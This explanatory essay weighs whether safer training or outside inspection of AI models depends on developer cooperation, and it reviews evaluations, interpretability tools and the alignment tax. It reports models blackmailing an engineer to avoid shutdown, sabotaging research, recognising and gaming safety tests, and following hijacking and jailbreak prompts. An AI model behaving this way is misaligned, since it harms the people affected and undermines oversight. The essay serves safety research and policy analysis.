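# Whether AI safety methods need developer adoption or can be applied by outside parties

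## Safer training, inspection, and the question of who can apply them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or behaviour their makers never intended. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models. Researchers design safer training methods, which are changes to a model's training objective, data or procedure intended to make the resulting model safer. They also build inspection tools, which test how a trained model behaves or examine its internal workings.

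Safer training and inspection differ in who can apply them. Only the developer, the organisation that trains a model and holds the files that make it up, can decide to train it differently. An outside party (anyone, such as an auditor, regulator or academic, who did not build the model and does not answer to its developer) may still be able to inspect it. This difference supports an argument for favouring inspection wherever developers might not cooperate. There is also a good argument the other way, and both depend on how developers make these models.

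### How a developer makes a language model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by connection strengths, and passes on a result. The connection strengths, called weights, stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with every input. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations for any text and alter the model, but people who only send it questions over the internet can do neither.

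The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes how developers produce those weights. After collecting and filtering data, a developer begins with pretraining, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training algorithm works to improve a score, called the objective. For text, the objective is usually to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model assigns probability *p* to the token that comes next, its penalty is −log *p*, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats. No programmer writes rules for the model's behaviour that someone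 could consult later.

Pretraining yields a base model, which has learned from a great deal of text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training changes the objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the algorithm reinforces those that earn a high reward. The reward may come from human preferences or, where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code, from an automatic check. As Bengio and colleagues explain, developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

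The developer then either publishes the weights (an open-weight model) or keeps them and offers access through a website or programming interface (a closed model). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outsider who dislikes how a closed model behaves cannot realistically build a better-behaved equivalent.

### A safer training method

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier experiments had placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of the relevant data for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using software tools. When the model was given tools,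 it fell back on patterns from pretraining, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced dilemmas similar to those in the tests and always declined the unethical option. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new responses under extra instructions, so that the assistant discussed the ethics of its choice, and deleted the instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%. A different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, while the test-like material had taken about 28 times as many.

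Kutasov and colleagues trust the advice data more because it looks so little like the test. Training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The general problem remains, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

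The team needed access to a model's weights and the means to fine-tune it in order to run these experiments. For the results to affect the public, the team also needed a role in the process that produces the released model. An academic could learn something by trying the same recipe on an open-weight model, but only Anthropic can apply it to Claude, and rivals would have to apply it to their own closed models.

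### Two inspection tools

The simplest form of inspection is a behavioural test, in which a tester gives the model a situation and observes what it does. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox of such tests. One language model, the "auditor", plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the "judge", scores the transcript for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and similar faults. Petri works on any large language model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made Petri a major part of how it measures models' tendency to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would regard the tool's results as neutral.

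A well-known weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may pick up on signs of a test and behave differently as a result. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers a partial check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into readable text using two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain real information about the activation.

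When Anthropic used the tool during a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognized the test, although Claude's output never mentioned one. Anthropic also tried the tool on a Claude variant it had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. Auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, which is still low but better than the under 3% for auditors who had only other interpretability tools. The descriptions can also be false, and they take a lot of compute to produce because each activation requires hundreds of tokens.

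This tool needs a model's activations, which can't be computed without its weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, lets anyone run the tool on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. To run it on Claude, whose weights are private, an outsider would need Anthropic's help. Outsiders can therefore run both this tool and Petri, but they can run Petri much more freely.

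### The argument for inspection

With these examples in hand, the case for inspection fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. A safer training method does nothing until a developer trains with it.
2. Developers bear the cost of the method and may decline it.
3. Someone other than the developer can run an inspection tool.
4. That person has less reason to overlook faults.
5. Therefore inspection research is more robust to unwilling developers.

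Calling inspection research "more robust" means that it keeps more of its value than safer-training research does when developers refuse to cooperate. Either kind of research could do more good when developers are willing.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Premise 2 rests on competition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on leading developers, points out that responsible developers pay more for safety while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money. It also supports premise 4, because a developer chasing speed and market position has to judge for itself when its product is too risky to release, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that internal auditors may go easy on a model because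 they do not want colleagues to see them as the people who slow things down. Apollo is an outside auditor and so has a stake in the point, but it concedes that an outside auditor with only a handful of large customers has a reason to please them.

Researchers proposed inspection as a way to recover from bad training before they proposed that outsiders do the inspecting. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported the view of Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, that interpretability gives the builder of an AI system a "mulligan", a golf term for a second attempt. The builder examines the system before release and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discards it and trains again. In this account, everyone involved works for the developer. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, came closer to the argument above. Two of its nineteen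 reasons are that good tools could make inspection an expected part of due diligence before release, and that regulators could write more effective rules if they or the companies had tools to audit models.

### The argument for training

The opposing case starts from what happens after an inspector finds something.

6. Inspection only reveals a fault. The model stays as it was.
7. Training can prevent a fault or remove it.
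8. Only the developer can retrain a closed model.
9. Therefore an inspector's finding repairs a closed model only if the developer acts on it, and inspection needs a willing developer too.

Apollo Research accepted much of this in 2023. It wrote that auditors could recommend against releasing a model but could not immediately tell the developer how to solve the problem, and that their recommendations were not binding. It saw little point in audits that lead to no intervention. The mulligan, a second training run, has a similar limit. It helps only if the developer understands what went wrong in the first run, since the same recipe is likely to produce the same fault. And if one developer shelves a dangerous model, a less careful competitor may release an equivalent one.

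Defenders of inspection reply that outside findings can lead to repairs. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The developers in these cases were cooperating, however. Two other replies depend less on the developer's goodwill. A company that expects an independent review may invest in safety before anyone has found a fault. Findings can also reach customers, insurers and governments, who cannot retrain a model but can refuse to buy, cover or permit it.

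The same tool can serve both purposes. A developer can use an interpretability method to examine a finished model, or can build it into the training objective so that the algorithm penalises signs of deception. Nanda favoured the first use and doubted that a tool would keep working in the second, because training might teach the model to defeat it. Other participants in a discussion of the list favoured the second, arguing that a tool used in training could steer a model away from deception before the model became sophisticated enough to fool it. Interpretability used in this way is a safer training method, so premise 1 applies to it in full.

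### What would settle the disagreement

Premises 1 and 3 assume that safety methods divide cleanly into those that need the developer and those that do not. Whether they do depends on what each kind of method requires from the developer, which could be a decision to train differently, its model weights, its data, or only its permission.

Premise 2 depends on the alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safer, and on the circumstances in which developers have accepted that loss. It also depends on whether a law could make adoption mandatory and whether anyone could verify that the developer had complied.

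Premise 3 raises the most questions. What can an inspector find by sending inputs alone, and what does access to weights or internal records add? Can a developer's training choices make a model harder for others to inspect? Who decides which outsiders get access? Premise 4 is also affected by the terms on which outsiders may publish, who pays the inspector, and who is accountable if an inspection misses something. The conclusion at 9 depends on whether anyone besides the developer has the power to require action on a finding.

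## Four ways a safety method can depend on the developer

To ask whether a safety method "needs the developer" is to ask four questions at once:

- Execution: who has to carry the method out?
- Access: who has to give permission, or hand over a model, data or records, before anyone can begin?
- Cost: who pays, in money, computing time or lost capability?
- Action: who has to do something with the result before it makes anyone safer?

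A single method often depends on the developer in some ways but not others. Outsiders have the skill to examine Claude with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders but lack the access. Anthropic paid to build Petri, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs it. OpenAI and other companies give government institutes access to models before release, and the institutes run the tests themselves. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that a company has no obligation to listen to the testers.

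These kinds of dependence also have different remedies. A donor can cover a method's cost but can't give outsiders access to a closed model. A law could require a company to give inspectors access without requiring it to act on their findings.

Six cases show how far the answers vary.

| Case | Execution | Access | Cost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new reward scheme at a closed company | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
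| A behavioural test through a public interface | Anyone with an account | The developer, on the terms it offers all customers | The tester | The developer, for a repair; customers and governments, for avoiding the model |
| Interpretability work on an open-weight model | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Nobody, once the weights are public | The researcher | Whoever runs or modifies the model |
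| Safety fine-tuning of an open-weight model by outsiders | The outsiders | Nobody, within the licence | The outsiders | Everyone who deploys the model, by choosing the safer copy |
| A safety-focused organisation training its own model | That organisation | Nobody, for its own model | Its donors or public funders | Whoever might use its model, or copy its method |
| Publishing text about AI that may enter training data | Any writer | Nobody for publishing; the developer for inclusion in training | The writer; the developer bears any loss of capability | The developer, by keeping the text in its training data |

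The reward scheme is the only method here that depends on the developer in all four ways. An academic might well invent a better way to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and publish it in full, but the developer still has to build it into a training run, pay for the run and accept whatever the model gets worse at.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Outside parties can run a behavioural test through a public interface without the developer's help, but they still depend on the developer for access. The developer sets the terms of service, can close a tester's account, and decides which filters are between the tester and the model.

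Government testers met a version of this problem in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British institute UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They still found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

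For comparison, the institutes tested closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. The public gets the models with safeguards on, so these tests almost certainly needed the American companies' help.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, testers no longer need its permission. CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way, under a White House plan that directs it to evaluate them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions meant to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often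 as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May shows what a tester gains by holding the weights. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It then ran nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that are not public. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from exam scoring. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success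 is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI reported abilities on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher.

DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with American models about two months old, but CAISI put it level with one about eight months old. The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a mathematics competition set, 97% to 92%, but lost to it, 44% to 60%, on a private test of translating code between programming languages.

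Premise 4 in the argument for inspection was that an outsider has less reason to overlook faults. But CAISI is not neutral. It is an American agency testing a Chinese rival, so it may have a reason to find faults. The US Commerce Secretary used the 2025 announcement to declare that American AI dominates. In 2026, CAISI guarded against suspicion of bias by fixing its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. Anyone who doubts the figures can also download V4 and rerun the public tests, but not the private ones, where much of the gap appeared.

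Such testing can provide safety results that developers mostly don't publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Only nine had a result by launch day. The companies may have tested more in private. Private firms also do some of the outside testing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular of GLM-5.3, an openly available model from China's Z.AI. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions.

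None of this obliges DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI to change anything. The people most likely to act are those choosing a model to build on, and they may be hard to reach. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and much of this use is hard to track.

### What outsiders can do with open weights

Weights allow experiments that no public interface supports, such as those that change a model's internal state midway through a text. LawZero's *Research* page describes one by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues at the nonprofit, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. They disturbed the activations of open-weight models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families at one sentence of a text, by blanking some out or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had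 disturbed. All the models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers blank out activations during training, so the researchers suspect that a model might use this kind of signal to work out that it is in training.

Outsiders with the weights can retrain the model as well as inspect it. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune DeepSeek's model to resist hijacking and publish the result. So although a safer training method does nothing until "a developer" trains with it (premise 1), for open-weight models that doesn't have to be the original developer.

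When outsiders fine-tune a model to make it safer, their copy doesn't replace the original and protects only people who choose it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems where nobody can monitor or withdraw them. Outside fine-tuning therefore does more against accidents than against deliberate misuse, since a criminal will keep the original. A deployer such as a hospital may prefer the safer copy, but someone still has to persuade each deployer to switch.

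Even after a developer releases a model's weights, the licence can somewhat limit outside parties' access. Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### An outsider that trains its own model

LawZero wants to avoid depending on existing developers by building a different kind of model, called Scientist AI. Bengio argues that pretraining teaches current models to imitate people, including human drives such as self-preservation, and that post-training then teaches them to produce whatever earns approval. He thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose.

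Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the alternative, which has three stages. The first, contextualisation, sorts the training text into facts and claims. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems are recorded as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular person made at a particular time. The model then treats a thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat as evidence about what people believe, and has to explain that evidence.

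The second stage trains a Predictor, *Q*, which takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). The target is the Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating prior beliefs *P*₀ on the dataset *D*ₙ. No training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor answers, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback the signal depends on how people react.

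The third stage is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of listed harms compared with not answering, and it withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether three steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, then a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

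Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even with this guardrail in place. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the networks that training might start from do this, and nothing in the training rewards moving towards it.

The proof covers less than the word "safe" might suggest. It excludes misuse by people and unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the posterior *P*ₙ rather than by the world itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the dataset contains no evidence of. A great deal also depends on contextualisation, for which the paper lists requirements but gives no finished algorithm.

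LawZero is still some way from having a competitive model. In April 2026, Bengio described two lines of experiments to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In one, LawZero trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it fine-tunes existing open-weight models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, gives 2027 as the target for the first working products.

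LawZero therefore doesn't depend on the big developers for execution or access, but cost is a major obstacle. Critics, as Wiblin summarises them, argue that leading models advance so fast, and are so expensive to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success.

His more practical answer is to start smaller, with LawZero's Predictor working first as a guardrail on other companies' agents, including Claude and Gemini. It would estimate the harm a proposed action might cause and block the action if the risk is too high. A business that deploys Claude could in principle install such a check between the model and its own systems without asking Anthropic to retrain anything, which would make the method less dependent on the developer. But outsiders couldn't install one on the models that Anthropic or Google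 run internally, which may include their most capable ones.

LawZero's training recipe would spread only if developers adopted it. Bengio said he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to what they already do.

### Writing for the training data

Publishing text that a developer may later train on seems to need the least cooperation. Language models learn from what people write about AI, so perhaps better writing would produce better models.

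*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of the idea, run by Geodesic Research, a group outside the big developers. The team pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

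The team then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. It had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held out another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, as a check. The figures are the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
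|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A coin toss would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text is weak evidence that the model had picked up bad intentions. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence of a real effect. The fall to 6% on the held-back questions is too, because Anthropic's work on Claude had shown that training on near-copies of a test can improve the score and little else. But the held-back questions share the test's two-option format, and choosing well between two options is very different from acting well over hours of autonomous work. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't do such work.

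The effect persisted after post-training. When both models had received identical post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. But bad examples added only late in training did lasting harm. These results make it unclear whether safety researchers should write less about dangerous AI.

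The good examples reduced capability somewhat. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The team calls this drop minimal, but a developer that competes on benchmarks may disagree.

One obstacle for outsiders working alone is the number of documents they would need. The synthetic documents averaged roughly 740 tokens. Making up 1% of a ten-trillion-token training set would take about 135 million documents of that length, and all of them would have to get through the developer's filters. Tice and colleagues do not know whether larger models need the same share or only a similar absolute amount. If a fixed amount is enough, outsiders would have a much better chance.

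Timing is the other obstacle, because outside writers can't control which data a model is trained on last. The experiments make this obstacle look larger, since most of the benefit came from adding only 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that version chose badly 15% of the time, against 13% for the version trained on good examples throughout. A developer can therefore apply the method to a base model it already has, with little extra training.

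Outsiders can still apply the late-stage recipe to an open-weight base model, which makes it another case of outside fine-tuning. They can also do the preparatory work for developers. The team released its documents, about 11 billion tokens of good and bad examples, so a willing company could try the method without writing any. This makes adoption easier, but developers still have to adopt the method.

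### Whether work on open models reaches closed ones

Much of what outsiders can do alone is possible only on open-weight models. A sceptic can fairly reply that these aren't the models to worry about most, because the leading systems are closed. Even if every outside project on open weights succeeded, Claude and Gemini would not change.

The measured gap in capability lends this some support. When the British and American institutes asked K3 to write working exploits for flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it did not achieve full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the comparison, but if he is right, a safety result from an open model might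 fail on a closed one because of this difference in generalisation.

One answer is that a method limited to open-weight models would still be worth having, because those models matter in themselves. American businesses already build on them, and one of them, K3, can attack a weakly defended network on its own, and nobody can recall it.

The other answer is that knowledge transfers, and there is decent evidence that it does. The capability gap is a matter of months. Clark cites the British institute's finding that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, got as far through the simulated network attack as an Anthropic model released less than seven months before it. Behaviour is converging too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American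 ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, whose weights are public, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Outsiders can therefore study a problem first noticed in closed models on a model they fully control. Anthropic and Geodesic, a developer and an outside group, also reached compatible conclusions about training data, with Anthropic tracing some of Claude's misbehaviour to patterns learned in pretraining.

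The reply works better for findings than for methods. Anyone can use a finding about how models behave, including a regulator deciding what to ask for. But someone who perfects an inspection tool on Llama still needs Anthropic's permission to use it on Claude's activations, and a training recipe perfected on an open model has no effect on a company's models until the company trains with it. Even checking whether a training result carries over to larger models can require the developer. Tice and colleagues say they don't know how their method behaves in models far larger than theirs. Each of their small models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, and the closed companies are the ones with both the larger models and the means to run the experiment on them.

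## The alignment tax and when developers pay it

Premise 2 in the argument for inspection was that a safer training method has drawbacks for developers, who may decline to use it. These drawbacks are called the alignment tax, or by some researchers the safety tax. They are negligible for some methods, while other methods ruin the model, so the strength of the premise depends heavily on the method. A developer will also weigh the tax against the harm an accident would do to the developer itself, and may give little weight to the harm it would do to everyone else.

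### From Yudkowsky to Christiano

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two hypothetical projects building very advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the careless project needed two, and at least twelve if the careless project needed ten.

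Yudkowsky had no measurements, so he argued from other kinds of engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has paid about 100 times the usual price per line for code that is almost free of bugs. He expected a careful AI project to spend its extra time on monitoring tools, longer tests and stopping to understand surprises that a careless team would patch over. These comparisons make it plausible that safety takes extra time or money, but they don't show how much a particular method would take.

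Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, used the term "alignment tax" in an August 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*. He meant the gap between an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and an AI that is as competent as possible. Wiktionary lists the talk as the first known use of the term and notes that Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while the maximum tax means that aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

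The EA Forum summarises two strategies that Christiano proposed. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Outside parties are much better placed to reduce the tax, since they can work on lower-tax methods on their own, while getting a company to pay requires some influence over it.

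### What a test score leaves out

Researchers usually measure the tax as a fall in test scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; *D*) − Φ(θ_safe; *D*),

where θ_pre is the model's weights before safety training, θ_safe is its weights afterwards, *D* is a set of general tests and Φ is the score on them. A model that scores 64 before and 57 after has paid a tax of 7 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

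The formula covers only the loss of performance, one of three kinds of alignment tax that Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, listed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A developer would also have to budget for delay and for development costs, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it started from. The training process took about nine months the first time and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

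Most of these development costs don't grow with the size of the model, so they are proportionally smaller for a larger one. Leike did not expect delays to keep shrinking, though. As models take on work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new training methods, and speeding up the existing methods won't produce them.

A fall in test scores is also a poor measure of lost customers. Leike suggested converting it into the extra computing power the aligned model needs, when in use, to get back to its old score. If it needs *T*% more, the tax is *T*%. A developer that has to generate two answers to every question and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. If it has to generate four answers on a tenth of its tasks, it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, but that includes an answer the developer would have generated anyway.)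 He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since businesses that use a model through an API can easily switch to another.

### Measuring the tax

Early evidence on the alignment tax was encouraging. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2021 that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that feedback training made the model worse at some standard tests of translation and question answering, but that mixing pretraining data into the process recovered most of the loss. The paper argued that the remaining loss mattered because an alignment tax encourages people to use unaligned models that are more capable.

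Developers train reasoning models to work through problems in a long chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering, and later safety training can damage that ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar experiment on the smaller s1.1-7B and tried to reduce the damage. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek's R1. Sun, Zhang and colleagues worked with an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

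The papers use different tests, so the table is only good for comparing rows from the same paper.

| Paper | Model and safety training | Capability score | Tax in points | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 30.9 | Harmful answers: 60% → 1% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | 7.1 | Harmful answers: 60% → 31% |
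| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 39.3 | Safe answers: 38% → 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, the same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 → 48.7 | 9.1 | Safe answers: 38% → 96% |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning | 64.3 → 57.3 (following instructions) | 7.0 | Safety score: 45 → 90 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a correction to each training step | 64.3 → 63.0 (following instructions) | 1.3 | Safety score: 45 → 87 |
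| Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-7B, reinforcement learning | 65.5 → 64.8 | 0.7 | Jailbreaks resisted: 53% → 98% |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-14B, reinforcement learning | 73.4 → 73.8 | −0.5 | Jailbreaks resisted: 56% → 100% |

The model behind s1.1-32B averaged 40.8 on the same tests before its reasoning training, so safety training on short refusals removed more capability than the reasoning training had added. That safety training took only ten minutes on eight high-end chips. A method can therefore require very little compute and still reduce capability by far more than any company would accept.

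### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the alignment tax comes from the safety data. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, every short refusal has the same brief reasoning attached, which probably teaches the model to stop thinking at length. Training on longer refusals reduced capability much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful questions. The two kinds of refusal also produced different amounts of safety, so they shouldn't be compared on capability loss alone.

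Xie and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar wording also contributes to the tax. Researchers often have a stronger model write the safety examples, so the model in training has to imitate text unlike its own. The team asked s1.1-7B to restate each example in its own words and trained it on the restatements, keeping the original wherever a restatement rambled or commented on the task. This reduced the tax from 39 points to 9. The same procedure recovered 21 points with another set of safety data but only 3 with a third, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

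The training algorithm makes a difference too. Each step of safety training moves the model's weights in a direction *g* that lowers the penalty for unsafe answers. The same step may undo something the model needs for other work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a small sample of general tasks to estimate which directions matter for general ability. They express these as perpendicular directions *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ of length one, and subtract the overlap from each step:

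*g*′ = *g* − Σⱼ ⟨*g*, *u*ⱼ⟩ *u*ⱼ,

where ⟨*g*, *u*ⱼ⟩ is the amount of *g* that points along *u*ⱼ. For a small enough step, the corrected direction still makes the model safer and leaves its performance on the sampled tasks roughly unchanged. It offers no guarantee for abilities that the sample doesn't cover.

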